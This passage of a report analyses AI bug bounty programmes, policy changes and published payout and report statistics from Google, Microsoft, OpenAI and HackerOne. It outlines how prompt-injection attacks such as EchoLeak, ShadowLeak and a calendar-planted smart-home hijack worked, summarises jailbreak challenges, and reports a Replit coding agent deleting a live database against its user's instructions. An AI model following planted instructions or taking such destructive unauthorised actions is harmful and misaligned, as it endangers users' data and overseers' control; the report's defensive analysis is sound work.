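Written rules don't always predict what a company does, even when they mention AI. Piao and colleagues list GitHub among the companies that take AI issues through a separate channel without rewards. Yet according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, GitHub paid $500 for a report of a prompt injection in its Copilot coding assistant. GitHub had first dismissed the report as a "known issue" that it couldn't reproduce, and the product hadn't changed when it reversed that decision.

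### Rule changes from 2018 to 2025

Piao and colleagues used archived web pages and the platforms' change logs to find 205 AI-related policy changes at 46 vendors between December 2018 and August 2025. In the first, Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Three vendors made changes in 2021 and 2022, seven in 2023, at least 20 in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025.

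About 38% of the changes concerned what was in scope or eligible, and 19% what was out of scope or ineligible. The rest covered matters such as rewards and testing rules. In 2024, 13 vendors explicitly added AI flaws to what they accept. As with Microsoft's Copilot bounty, the wider scope alone would have increased the number of valid reports.

Piao and colleagues also conclude that vendors addressed AI flaws later than academics did, and later than the first public incidents. Their best example is model extraction. Researchers published the first such attack in 2016, but the first vendors in the study to say it was in scope were Google and Microsoft, in 2023. That date shows when the wording changed, but Piao and colleagues acknowledge that a company could have accepted a stolen model as an ordinary breach of confidentiality years earlier.

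They find a much shorter delay for prompt injection, but they date Asana's note on the subject to March 2020 in one place and June 2020 in another. Both dates look wrong, because people only started using the term "prompt injection" in 2022. Perhaps they recorded the date of an older version of the page. Without Asana, it isn't clear that any vendor addressed prompt injection before it became a problem.

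### The comparison with public incidents

Piao and colleagues compared vendors' rules with public failures using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They linked 320 incidents up to December 2024 to 47 vendors. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%, so content safety problems accounted for 41%. Yet only about 5% of vendors accept reports of these problems.

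There is a real gap here, but comparing 41% with 5% exaggerates it because the two figures cover different companies. The 5% must be a share of all 264 vendors, including the 96 that accept no reports about anything. Ten policies list harmful or insecure output as in scope, and ten is already 21% of the 48 vendors that mention AI flaws. Among the companies that the incidents involve, then, perhaps one in five accepts reports of harmful output, or fewer if some of those ten only want the insecure kind. (The 41% isn't solid either. The paper also says that toxic content and false information alone account for 47% of incidents, which is more than the broader categories that contain them.)

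Counting each vendor once understates the importance of OpenAI's refusal to accept reports of false answers. OpenAI accounts for about a fifth of all company mentions in these incidents and 26% of those involving misinformation, so its refusal matters more than the rules of dozens of smaller companies.

The incident data also depend heavily on the news. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that volunteers submit most of the database's material, mainly news articles. Of 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named people. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), volunteers submit only a very small fraction of the incidents that appear in the media, and almost all of those they submit come from English-language reports.

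The database is likely to include a chatbot that says something shocking to an American teenager, but probably not a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. It can't include data theft that nobody notices. So it may overstate toxic output compared with security breaches, but it may understate discrimination, which is counted in the same 26%. It's therefore hard to say whether the true share of content problems is above or below 41%.

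The definition of an incident matters even more than the news coverage. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) describe altered street signs that can fool a machine learning system, but they don't count this as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the vulnerability. In *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, Atherton and McGregor (2026) tell editors to record such a vulnerability as an "issue". Even so, Mengesha and colleagues found three safety tests of chatbots among the incidents for 2025.

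This rule would produce a gap between bounty scope and incidents even if every vendor had chosen its scope sensibly. When a researcher reports a flaw like EchoLeak and the company fixes it before anyone exploits it, there is no incident to record. As bounty programmes improve, fewer security flaws become incidents, so content problems make up a larger share of the incidents that remain.

The effect is easier to see in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collects 487 public records of reported flaws and actual harm involving AI agents and other autonomous systems. Only 2 of the 199 flaws that came to light through responsible disclosure had harmed anyone, compared with 87 of the 92 failures that involved no attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that these proportions reflect how each kind of case becomes public, not how risky agents are. The registry also leaves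 out bias audits and most jailbreaks that only produce text, so it can't confirm or correct the 41%.

Bounty programmes could miss accidents as well as content problems. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database after its user had repeatedly told it not to make changes. The incident involved no attacker or offensive text, and no row in the table of accepted flaws clearly covers it. A company could receive hundreds of valid reports a year and still learn very little about accidents like this one.

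Vendors may also leave a problem out of their bounty rules while taking it seriously elsewhere. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared AI incidents with the risk warnings that companies listed in the US must give investors. The companies had warned of the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to elections or the news media. Some of these incidents come from the same database, so the comparison has some of the same biases. Still, it suggests that companies' documents mostly cover risks that could cost the companies money.

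Harmful chatbot output can be one of those risks. In November 2024, Google's Gemini generated a message telling a student to die. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned investors about that type of risk before and after the incident. Google doesn't pay bounties for content issues, so its bounty figures would not show a problem that Alphabet considered serious enough to disclose to shareholders.

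## What the companies' own programmes report finding

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish some totals from their bounty programmes, but none of these totals shows how many of the flaws were prompt injections. Google gives separate figures for AI, mostly dollar amounts. Microsoft doesn't separate AI from its other products. OpenAI's total covers AI products, but it mixes flaws in the models with ordinary flaws in the websites and apps around them.

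### Google

In October 2023 Google began paying for reports of flaws in its generative AI products. Over the next year it received more than 140 reports and paid more than $50,000. About one report in six, or roughly 23, led a product team to change something. Google says this rate was similar to that of its other bounty programmes, which is mildly surprising given how much trouble its staff had reproducing AI flaws. The share of valid reports may be higher, because a team can accept that a flaw is real and decide not to fix it.

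Google mentions prompt injection and the theft of training data as new types of flaw, but doesn't give a number for either. MediaPost gives slightly higher figures for 2024, about 150 reports and $55,000, also without a breakdown.

In 2024, Google still handled AI reports through its abuse programme. Google (2025) counted more than 250 valid abuse bugs that year and paid over $290,000 for them, about a fifth of it for AI flaws. Treating the total number of abuse bugs as a count of AI flaws would give a figure that is far too high.

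Google's AI payouts then rose enormously in 2025, but it's hard to say by exactly how much. In its main review of the year, Google reports paying over $17 million across all programmes and leaves the details of each one to a longer post. News outlets disagree about the AI part:

- heise online's *Google* puts AI rewards for 2025 at $890,000, of which $390,000 came from the new AI programme that opened in October.
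- TechRadar's *Google paid over $17 million to bug hunters in 2025* gives $350,000 for the new programme and $890,000 for "total AI-related payouts", without making clear whether that total covers one year.
- SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* attributes the whole $890,000 to the AI programme.

Google's main review doesn't include these AI figures, so it doesn't resolve the $40,000 difference between heise online's and TechRadar's figures. SecurityWeek's account only makes sense if Google counted AI rewards from before October in the new programme's total.

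The $890,000 Google paid for AI flaws may cover 2025 alone or be a running total since 2023. Google had paid only about $55,000 by the end of 2024, so it paid at least about $835,000 in 2025. On either reading, AI payouts were at least 15 times higher than the year before and made up about 5% of everything Google paid in bounties.

A live hacking event explains this better than a general rise in Google's rewards does. Abuse rewards unrelated to AI only about doubled from 2024, to $482,000, according to SecurityWeek. In April 2025 Google invited researchers to Tokyo for its first live hacking event devoted to AI, and paid them over $400,000 for more than 70 reports. By 6 October, according to Infosecurity Magazine, researchers had earned "over $430,000" for AI flaws since Google started paying for them. If that figure includes all the Tokyo awards, nearly all the money Google paid for AI flaws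 in the first two years came from that event.

Google must have paid about another $500,000 in the last three months of 2025. It opened the new programme that October, with higher rewards, and held another live event in Mexico City where AI was among the targets. The steep rise in 2025 therefore mostly reflects the timing of Google's higher rewards and live events.

The average payment changed just as sharply. In the first year Google paid about $360 for each AI report it received, counting the ones that earned nothing. In Tokyo it paid about $5,700. The invited researchers were presumably better than the average person who sends Google a complaint about a chatbot, and they could concentrate on flaws that Google wanted to hear about. (heise online and TechRadar both describe the Tokyo reports as valid, but Google's review says only that researchers filed them. If Google rejected some, it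 paid even more for each flaw.)

*Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP)*, a poster by Google's Kotheimer and Di Bartolo for the DEF CON 34 security conference, gives two examples of what the programme covers, rogue actions and the theft of sensitive data. In both, the cause is an indirect prompt injection. This supports the idea that Google pays for injections according to the harm they do. But their summary has no counts, so it doesn't show whether most of the money went to reports of data theft, rogue actions or something else.

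The AI total may leave out some flaws in Google's AI features. heise online reports that researchers found errors in how Gemini works on Android phones, including ways to get past the lock screen, and it lists them under the Android programme. That programme paid about $2.9 million in 2025, and Google doesn't say how much of that was for Gemini.

### Microsoft

Microsoft pays more than Google, but its totals are less useful for studying AI. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* (2026) reports that Microsoft paid over $20 million for 2,531 eligible reports from 562 researchers between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft (2025) reports paying $17 million to 344 researchers the year before. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record $17 million in bounties over the last 12 months* puts the number of eligible reports that year at 1,469.

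Eligible reports rose by 72%, but total payments rose by only about 18%, so the average payment fell from roughly $11,600 to $7,900.

Part of the increase came from new rules. In December 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that all its online services would be in scope by default, including new ones from the day of release. It also began to reward flaws in some third-party and open-source software. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft paid over $800,000 for more than 300 reports that wouldn't have qualified before. These reports make up a little over a quarter of the increase. They earned less than average, about $2,700 each, but leaving them out raises the year's average award only to about $8,600, so they don't explain most of the fall in that average.

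eSecurity Planet links a jump in reports in the second half of the year to researchers using AI. It would be easy to misread this as a jump in reports about AI products. A researcher who uses a language model to find a bug in Windows adds to Microsoft's total without showing anything about Copilot. If AI tools also make it easier to find small bugs, that would help to explain why Microsoft paid less per report.

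Microsoft's published totals don't count AI flaws separately in either year. The company mentions AI as a priority, lists changes to its Copilot programme, and added an AI award category to the bounty for its business software, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform. AI flaws therefore turn up in at least two programmes, and there may also be some in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The totals don't show whether Copilot products account for 50 of the 2,531 reports or 500.

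The number of eligible reports isn't quite a count of flaws. Microsoft says researchers helped it find and fix "more than a thousand potential vulnerabilities" in the year it had 1,469 eligible reports. Microsoft's figure is imprecise, but an eligible report is clearly not the same thing as a fixed vulnerability. ITPro says Microsoft's yearly award total already includes the awards from its live events, so adding them would count them twice.

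### OpenAI

OpenAI's count comes from its Bugcrowd page, which shows how many submissions have earned a reward. News reports that quoted the number at different times provide a rough history.

Fortune (2023) reported 14 flaws very soon after OpenAI's bug bounty programme opened in April 2023. Most earned between $200 and $300, but one earned $6,500, and the average was $1,287.50. By the middle of June, OpenAI had accepted 50 flaws and paid an average of about $786, according to The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*. eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max* gives 209 rewarded submissions by late March 2025. A year later, a few days after OpenAI opened its separate safety programme, DIGIT reported 417.

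OpenAI accepted about 25 flaws a month in the first two months, then rewarded fewer than 8 a month until March 2025 and about 17 a month over the following year. When a company first offers to pay for flaws in its products, researchers rush to test them and find the easy flaws first, so the drop in the summer of 2023 probably doesn't mean that ChatGPT became three times as secure. The Record reported that over 4,500 people had signed up by June, so most had evidently found nothing that OpenAI would accept.

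The later increase has at least two possible causes, and the count alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. OpenAI raised its maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, at the start of the faster year. That July it also released ChatGPT agent, which gave researchers a more complicated product to attack.

The higher maximum reward doesn't seem to have changed what a typical researcher earns. DIGIT gives an average of $590.95 for the three months before its report, below the June 2023 average. OpenAI was evidently paying mostly for fairly minor flaws.

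When DIGIT checked, the safety programme had rewarded two submissions, paying $500 on average. That is too few, and too soon after the launch, to show how common agent hijacking is, but later counts can be compared with it.

None of these counts is broken down by type or severity of flaw. The 417 rewarded security flaws could be mostly website bugs unrelated to AI, which is fairly likely given OpenAI's early ban on reports about model output. Researchers can't easily supply the missing detail, because an earlier version of the rules required them to keep their findings confidential until OpenAI authorised release, which it aimed to do within 90 days.

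Public records should eventually show more, because OpenAI now assigns CVEs to security flaws that outsiders find in its products and publishes the records. It excludes jailbreaks, false answers and ways around its content policies, so the records will show very little about how often ChatGPT produces output it shouldn't.

### Live hacking events

Google and Microsoft both hold events at which researchers attack chosen products for a few days, often with the company's engineers in the same room. The companies publish separate totals for these events, which are easier to examine than a whole year's figures. Each average below is the total amount awarded divided by the number of reports.

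| Event | Main targets | Reports | Awards | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Tokyo, April 2025 | AI | More than 70 | Over $400,000 | About $5,700 |
| Google, Sunnyvale, June 2025 | Cloud | 130 | $1.6 million | About $12,300 |
| Google, Las Vegas, August 2025 | Not stated | 77 | $380,000 | About $4,900 |
| Google, Mexico City, October 2025 | AI, Android, cloud and others | 107 | $566,000 | About $5,300 |
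| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2025 | Copilot and cloud | More than 600 | Over $1.6 million | About $2,700 |
| Microsoft, Zero Day Quest 2026 | Cloud and AI | Nearly 700 | $2.3 million | About $3,300 |

In Sunnyvale, Google paid more than twice as much per report for cloud flaws as it did in Tokyo for AI flaws. The gap may reflect the programmes' reward limits rather than how dangerous the flaws were. Google's cloud programme already offered up to $151,515 for a single flaw, while its abuse programme, which handled AI at the time, offered at most $13,337.

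The reward total for an event can also grow after it ends. Arghire, in *Google Paid Out $458,000 at Live Hacking Event*, reported 107 submissions from 38 researchers in Mexico City. Google's later review has the same 107 reports but $566,000 in rewards "to date", nearly a quarter more. Google presumably hadn't finished judging the reports when it published the first figure.

The totals in Microsoft's *Zero Day Quest 2025* (2025) cover a qualifying challenge as well as the live event. The challenge is open to many more people, so it probably attracts more reports that earn little or nothing, which would explain Microsoft's lower averages.

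Microsoft also reported that researchers found more than 80 "high-impact Cloud and AI security vulnerabilities" in 2026, in a statement reproduced in WindPress' *Zero Day Quest 2026*. SC Media's *Microsoft awards $2.3 million in Zero Day Quest hacking contest* links these to the live event, whereas the figure of nearly 700 includes the qualifying challenge. The two numbers therefore can't be used to calculate a meaningful success rate.

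Microsoft names three kinds of problem that researchers found. The first is credential exposure, where passwords or digital keys end up somewhere an attacker can read them. The second is chains of server-side request forgery, where an attacker tricks a server into sending requests that the attacker couldn't send directly. The third is cross-tenant access, where someone with an account at one organisation can reach another organisation's area of a shared service. Many of the findings involved weak identity checks or weak separation between customers.

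All of these are familiar problems in cloud computing, and Microsoft's summary doesn't mention prompt injection. But the event covered Azure, Microsoft's identity services, Microsoft 365, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform as well as Copilot, and the summary doesn't separate cloud flaws from AI flaws. Nearly all of the 80 flaws could have been in Azure, so the list can't show whether AI products mostly fail in ordinary ways. It supports only the weaker conclusion that anyone securing an AI product that runs on a shared cloud has to worry about the cloud too.

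### The model's part and the software's part

A yearly total counts each case once, however many things went wrong. Individual cases show that a language model's mistake usually harms people only when the software around the model also contributes.

In EchoLeak, the model followed the instructions in the outsider's email. That alone would only have put a strange answer on the employee's screen. The theft also required ordinary software that fetched the image automatically, and a rule about image sources that let the request through. Automatic image loading is an old problem, because marketers have used remote images for decades to find out who opens their emails, and many email programs block them for that reason.

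The distinction matters when deciding what to fix. Microsoft can train Copilot to ignore instructions in emails, but it can't be sure the training will hold against every wording. It can be much more confident about a rule that stops the software from contacting unknown servers. Yet counting EchoLeak as "prompt injection" draws attention to the model and away from the image rule.

Closing that one route wouldn't stop all data theft. In ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the data left from OpenAI's servers, so a rule about images in the user's software wouldn't have stopped it. The model made much the same mistake in both cases, but the companies needed to fix different software.

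Google's best-known example, which involves no data theft, is a flaw that let an attacker open smart shutters and turn off lights by planting instructions in a Google Calendar event, as described in Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. The model again followed text it should only have read. The conventional weakness was in permissions, because Google's assistant could operate devices in someone's home and the system evidently let a calendar entry trigger them. Requiring the homeowner to confirm the action would have stopped the attack even if the model had still followed the planted instructions.

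The lock-screen flaws in Gemini on Android may come from the phone's access checks rather than from a mistake by the model. For example, a thief might pick up a locked phone and ask Gemini to do something that should require a passcode. If Gemini does it, the model has interpreted the request correctly, but the phone has let it act before checking who was asking. heise online describes the flaws as logic errors, which fits this reading but doesn't explain how any particular one worked.

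Many public notices are too short to show whether a flaw involves prompt injection or a fault in ordinary code. A list of Microsoft advisories, *CVE-2026-21521 Word Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, includes CVE-2026-24307, a flaw that could let an unauthorised attacker obtain information from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft gives the cause as "improper validation of specified type of input". That could describe a prompt injection, since an email is a kind of input, but it could equally describe ordinary code that accepts a badly formed request before the model sees it. A researcher counting Copilot data leaks would group this flaw with EchoLeak, though the two may have different causes.

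### Jailbreak challenges

Companies that exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties sometimes test for them in separate challenges. In these challenges, unlike in a bounty, the company chooses the target, usually decides who may take part, and defines in advance what counts as success.

In July 2025 OpenAI invited people with experience in security, AI testing or biological and chemical risk to attack ChatGPT agent (*Agent bio bug bounty*, 2025). It set ten questions about biology and chemistry that the product was supposed to refuse. The main prize of $25,000 was for a "universal" jailbreak, a single prompt that would get answers to all ten questions from a clean chat. The first team to get all ten answers with several different prompts would receive $10,000.

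A fixed target makes success easy to judge, but the prize rules make the number of winners an almost useless measure of how many weaknesses exist. If ten people each found a different universal jailbreak, only one would win the main prize. Someone whose prompt worked on nine questions out of ten would have found a serious weakness but would not win the main prize, although OpenAI said it might pay something for a partial success.

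OpenAI also required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers and any findings. That is sensible for material about biological weapons, but it means participants can't tell anyone whether they succeeded, so outsiders depend on OpenAI to publish the result.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published results from two such tests of its "constitutional classifiers", separate systems that screen users' questions and the model's answers. In the first, according to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. But the version they attacked refused too many harmless questions to be ready for ordinary users.

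In February 2025 Anthropic put a more usable version online for about a week, this time with eight questions, and let anyone try it. The 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. Four of them got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak.

Unlike bounty totals, these tests show outsiders how many people tried and for how long. None of the 183 participants found a universal jailbreak, which is good evidence, but not proof, that one was hard to find. If each participant had an independent 1.6% chance of finding one, there would still be about a 5% chance that all 183 would fail. At the same rate, about 16 of a thousand equally skilled attackers would succeed.

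The two tests are harder to compare because Anthropic changed the classifiers, the number of questions and the way it recruited people. The success in February therefore doesn't show that its protection had become weaker. Neither result should be counted with OpenAI's 417 rewarded flaws, because someone who gets a model to answer all of Anthropic's questions has defeated specific safeguards on specific topics and hasn't necessarily gained access to anyone's data.

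## How to read the growth figures of bounty platforms

HackerOne runs bug bounty programmes and other security tests for many companies, so its statistics cover far more products than Google's, Microsoft's or OpenAI's. They also sound more alarming. Valid reports of AI flaws rose 210% in one year, and reports of prompt injection rose 540%. But HackerOne publishes these growth rates without stating how many AI reports they are based on. A large percentage increase can come from a handful of reports, or from researchers having more AI products to test.

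### HackerOne's figures since 2024

In HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2024), 55% of researchers' AI reports were about "AI safety", HackerOne's term for harmful output such as weapons instructions or offensive language. This category includes most jailbreaks and content issues. The rest were about "AI security", meaning attacks that expose data, tamper with a system or disable it. Safety reports earned $401 on average and security reports $689.

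HackerOne says safety flaws earn lower rewards because they are easier to find and report. An engineer at Snap, which makes Snapchat, was surprised that many of the researchers who got around its safety filters knew little about AI. Only a limited number of programmes accepted safety reports, but safety reports still outnumbered security reports, so a few companies' rules had a large effect on the total.

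HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) covers July 2024 to June 2025. Besides the rises in AI reports and prompt injection, it records increases of 152% in disclosure of sensitive information and 339% in total rewards for AI flaws. The number of programmes involving AI rose 270%, to 1,121.

HackerOne also says that 65% of "the 210% increase" were security issues and 35% were safety issues. That could describe all the valid AI reports in 2025 or only the additional ones. Suppose there were 100 AI reports in 2024, 55 of them about safety. There would then be 310 in 2025, with about 109 about safety on the first reading and 129 on the second. Either way, safety reports roughly doubled and security reports at least quadrupled. (This is approximate, because the 55% describes submitted reports and the later split describes valid ones.)

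HackerOne (2026) published the latest figures in a summary of its tenth report. Valid AI reports rose 222% over two years. Reports of system prompt leakage rose 557%, misinformation 455% and improper output handling 264%.

These figures all cover flaws in AI products, not reports written with AI. In HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can't Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, the company's director of triage describes seeing both. The figures also include some fairly ordinary flaws, since HackerOne's examples of AI security issues include exposed endpoints, which are access points to a system that outsiders shouldn't be able to reach.

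### A rough estimate of the missing counts

HackerOne's 2025 report gives exact counts of valid reports for 13 older types of flaw, from 13,197 for cross-site scripting down to 659 for uncontrolled resource consumption. Prompt injection isn't in that table, and the text gives no total for AI reports.

*AI vulnerability reports surge as hackbots reshape cyber risks* (Knowles, 2025) gives the most useful absolute figure. HackerOne's programmes paid more than $2.1 million for AI flaws, about 2.6% of the $81 million they paid for all flaws.

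These figures also allow a rough estimate of the number of reports. If AI rewards rose 339% to $2.1 million in 2025, they were about $480,000 in 2024. With 55% of reports about safety, the 2024 averages work out to about $530 per report. Dividing $480,000 by $530 gives about 900 AI reports in 2024. A 210% rise brings that to about 2,800 in 2025, or roughly 3% of all valid reports on the platform.

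This estimate could easily be far off, because it leaves out valid reports that earned nothing and combines figures from two editions that may use different definitions. Still, AI reports probably numbered in the low thousands in 2025, compared with over 13,000 for cross-site scripting alone.

Total rewards for AI reports grew by a factor of 4.39 and the number of reports by a factor of 3.1, so the average payment per report rose by about 42%. At 2024 rates, the shift from safety to security reports would have raised the average by only about 10%. Companies must therefore have raised their rates for AI flaws, or researchers must have found more serious ones.

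If companies did raise their rates, that probably explains some of the growth in AI reports. HackerOne examined 68 cases in which a programme cut its rewards by at least 20%, and found that valid reports fell by an average of 22% from the 12 weeks before the cut to the 12 weeks after. There was no comparison group, so other changes could explain some of the fall. But if lower pay drives researchers away, higher pay presumably attracts them.

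### Reports per programme

More programmes should produce more reports even if the products are no weaker than before. Compared with the year before, 2025 had 3.1 times as many valid AI reports and 3.7 times as many programmes. On these figures, the surge in reports came from having more programmes, because the average programme received about 16% fewer valid AI reports (3.1 / 3.7 = 0.84).

HackerOne's definition of those programmes undermines the calculation. The 1,121 are programmes "with AI in scope or with a valid AI report", so a company whose rules never mention AI is counted once it accepts one AI report. If 300 programmes receive 600 AI reports one year and 600 again the next, when 200 other programmes also receive one each, the average falls from 2 to 1.6, although the original 300 received as many reports as before.

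Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025) repeats the full definition. But HackerOne (2025) left out the second half in its press release and described all 1,121 as programmes that "included AI in scope". Anyone who read only the release would have had no reason to doubt the calculation.

The full report and Knowles both say that programmes grew by 270%, but Knowles also gives a growth figure of 73% alongside the same number, 1,121. The 73% describes "new AI assets". An asset is a single product or system that a programme lists, so one programme can have many. Reading the 73% as programme growth would wrongly imply that reports per programme had risen to 1.8 times their earlier level.

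Knowles's 73% may have a real basis. In 2024 HackerOne reported that AI assets had grown 171% in a year and would soon pass 1,000, so customers had added roughly 630. If they added another 1,121 the next year, that would be about 78% more than the year before, which is close to 73%. The total would then have roughly doubled, and reports per asset would have risen by about half. But it would be an odd coincidence for the number of programmes and the number of new assets both to be 1,121, so one of the two labels is probably wrong.

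In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, says the number of programmes with AI assets in scope doubled in two years, while valid AI reports rose 222%. That works out at about 1.6 times as many valid reports per programme.

| Measure of scope | Growth in scope | Growth in valid AI reports | Reports per programme or asset, compared with 2024 |
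|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes with AI in scope or a valid AI report, 2024 to 2025 | 3.7 times | 3.1 times | 0.84 |
| AI assets, 2024 to 2025, if Knowles's label is right | About 2.1 times | 3.1 times | About 1.5 |
| Programmes with AI assets in scope, 2024 to 2026 | 2 times | 3.22 times | 1.6 |

Sprague's figure is hard to reconcile with the 2025 report, even if she used a narrower definition. A 270% rise to 1,121 programmes implies about 300 in 2024, so a doubling would leave no more than about 600 with AI in scope. Unless that number peaked in between, about 500 of the 1,121 programmes in 2025 must have qualified only because they had received an AI report. That seems like a lot, and HackerOne may have revised its figures.

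Even so, Sprague's measure is the better denominator, because a company decides what is in scope before the reports arrive. Reports per programme therefore probably rose over the two years. That rise isn't enough to show that the average AI product became less secure, because companies were also paying more for each AI report, and the share of surveyed researchers who focus on AI rose from 9% to 19% in a year.

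The rise in prompt injection is easier to establish. Reports of it grew 6.4-fold in 2025. That is 1.7 times as many per programme, even with HackerOne's broad definition, and about three times as many per asset if Knowles's label is right. One likely reason is that companies have connected models to more of their systems. Justin Gardner, a bug bounty hunter on a HackerOne panel, said the integration of AI into business functions had "skyrocketed" and that he thought many of the flaws came from there. Researchers were also paying more attention, since 82% of those HackerOne surveyed in 2025 said they were developing prompt injection skills. The reports can't show how much of the rise each reason explains.

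### The second year of growth

The 222% rise in the later report covers both years since 2024, so it includes the 210% rise in the earlier one. If there were 100 valid AI reports in 2024, there were 310 in 2025 and 322 in 2026, so growth in the second year was only about 4%. Reading the two figures as successive annual increases would put the 2026 total at about ten times the 2024 total.

Total valid reports on the platform rose about 9% in the same year, from 84,900 to 92,194. If the figures are comparable, AI flaws made up a slightly smaller share of reports than before. That would fit OpenAI's experience in 2023, when the number of accepted flaws fell sharply after an initial rush.

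The comparison depends on HackerOne using the same 2024 baseline in both editions, and it appears to revise its baselines. The 2024 edition gives an average bounty of $1,116, but the 2025 edition lists $1,090 as a 4% increase, which implies an earlier average of about $1,048. The 2024 total for valid reports also seems to have changed, though by less than 2%.

A larger revision to the AI figures would change the growth rate considerably. If HackerOne later found 20% more AI reports in its 2024 data and did not change the 2025 count, growth in the second year would be 25%. If it instead removed 10% of them, AI reports would have fallen by about 6%. The 4% is therefore too sensitive to revisions to show that AI reports have levelled off, but there is no good evidence that they kept growing as they did in 2025.

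HackerOne also uses two-year comparisons elsewhere in its 2026 summary, including for the backlog of flaws that companies haven't fixed, so it may not have chosen this one to hide a flat year.

### What growth shows about a category

Most categories of AI flaw will grow when the total does, so the change in a category's share of AI reports is more useful than its growth alone. That change is the category's growth divided by the growth in all AI reports. For example, system prompt leakage grew 6.57 times while all AI reports grew 3.22 times, so its share about doubled.

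| Category | Period | Increase in reports | Share of AI reports, compared with 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 2024 to 2025 | 540% | 2.1 times |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2024 to 2025 | 152% | 0.8 times |
| System prompt leakage | 2024 to 2026 | 557% | 2.0 times |
| Misinformation | 2024 to 2026 | 455% | 1.7 times |
| Improper output handling | 2024 to 2026 | 264% | 1.1 times |

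Of the five categories that HackerOne presents as notable increases, improper output handling barely outpaced AI reports as a whole, and the share for sensitive information disclosure fell by about a fifth. In the 2025 report's full breakdown, seven of the ten categories grew by less than 210%, and one of those shrank by 5%. Prompt injection's growth was unusual and doesn't represent AI flaws in general.

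A category's share of reports can double and still be very small. HackerOne's 557% increase in system prompt leakage reports could be a rise from 7 reports to 46 or from 70 to 460. If there were about 900 AI reports in 2024, the first rise would take system prompt leakage from under 1% of AI reports to under 2%, and the second would take it from about 8% to 16%. Most companies would want to know which is true before spending money on the problem.

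The missing count for prompt injection matters in the same way. If 10% of AI reports in 2024 were about prompt injection, reports about everything else rose to 2.7 times their 2024 level the following year. If 30% were, the other reports rose to only 1.7 times their 2024 level, and prompt injection accounted for most of the overall increase.

The fastest-growing flaw isn't necessarily the most common one. HackerOne says in a press release that prompt injection "tops the threat list" and supports this with the 540% growth figure. Prompt injection may well be the most common AI flaw, but its growth rate can't show that. Reports of cross-site scripting, for example, fell 14% in 2025, by roughly 2,100, but it still had more valid reports than any other flaw HackerOne listed.

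Changes in the labels could also produce growth. The 2025 report sorts AI flaws by an older OWASP list that has no category for system prompt leakage, while the 2026 summary uses names from OWASP's 2025 edition. To calculate growth since 2024, HackerOne had to find leaks among reports it had filed under other names. If it missed some, the starting number is too low and 557% is too high.

Researchers often extract a system prompt by direct prompt injection, so the same report can fit either label. That might explain why the 2026 summary doesn't highlight prompt injection. If the three categories it names grew fastest, prompt injection reports grew by less than 264% over two years. They grew 540% in the first year, so they would have had to fall by more than 40% in the second. That would be surprising, so HackerOne more likely moved some reports to other labels or chose different categories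 to highlight.

Companies also disagree about whether some of these findings are flaws. Microsoft, for instance, doesn't treat system prompt extraction as a vulnerability, so the rise in leakage reports must come from companies that do. The number may have risen partly because more companies decided to accept such reports.

The number of companies behind the misinformation reports could be smaller still. Only one of the 264 vendors that Piao and colleagues studied had a policy that listed false answers as in scope. HackerOne also sells AI red teaming, in which a company invites researchers to look for safety and security flaws in a product. If HackerOne includes red teaming results in its totals, one large exercise could account for much of the 455% growth.

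### Other platforms

Bugcrowd, the platform that hosts OpenAI's programmes, has published figures that are easy to confuse with HackerOne's. Based on surveys and interviews with more than 2,000 people, Bugcrowd (2026) found that 82% of hackers use AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023. That figure measures how researchers work, not how many flaws AI products have.

In the same research, 65% of respondents said they had chosen not to disclose a vulnerability because there was no clear way to report it. The question wasn't limited to AI, but more than a third of AI vendors have no reporting channel, so platform totals probably miss many AI flaws. The closest figure to a count of AI flaws on Bugcrowd is still OpenAI's mixed total of rewarded submissions.

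Synack (2026), another security testing company, reports that "AI and LLM security missions" on its platform rose 120% in 2025. This figure measures testing, so it would have risen even if the testers had found nothing. It suggests that demand for AI testing was growing beyond HackerOne's customers, which would increase the number of AI reports even if products were not getting worse.

Cobalt, which sells penetration tests, offers a more informative figure, the share of findings its testers rate as high risk. In a penetration test, a company pays a team to attack a chosen system for a limited time. According to Help Net Security's *Companies keep bolting AI onto their products* (2026), that share is about one in three for AI systems and about one in eight for other systems, and the gap has lasted two years. The share doesn't rise just because more customers buy tests, but it could mislead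 if testers leave minor AI problems out of their reports, or if customers mainly pay to test the AI systems that worry them most.

### The platforms' commercial interest

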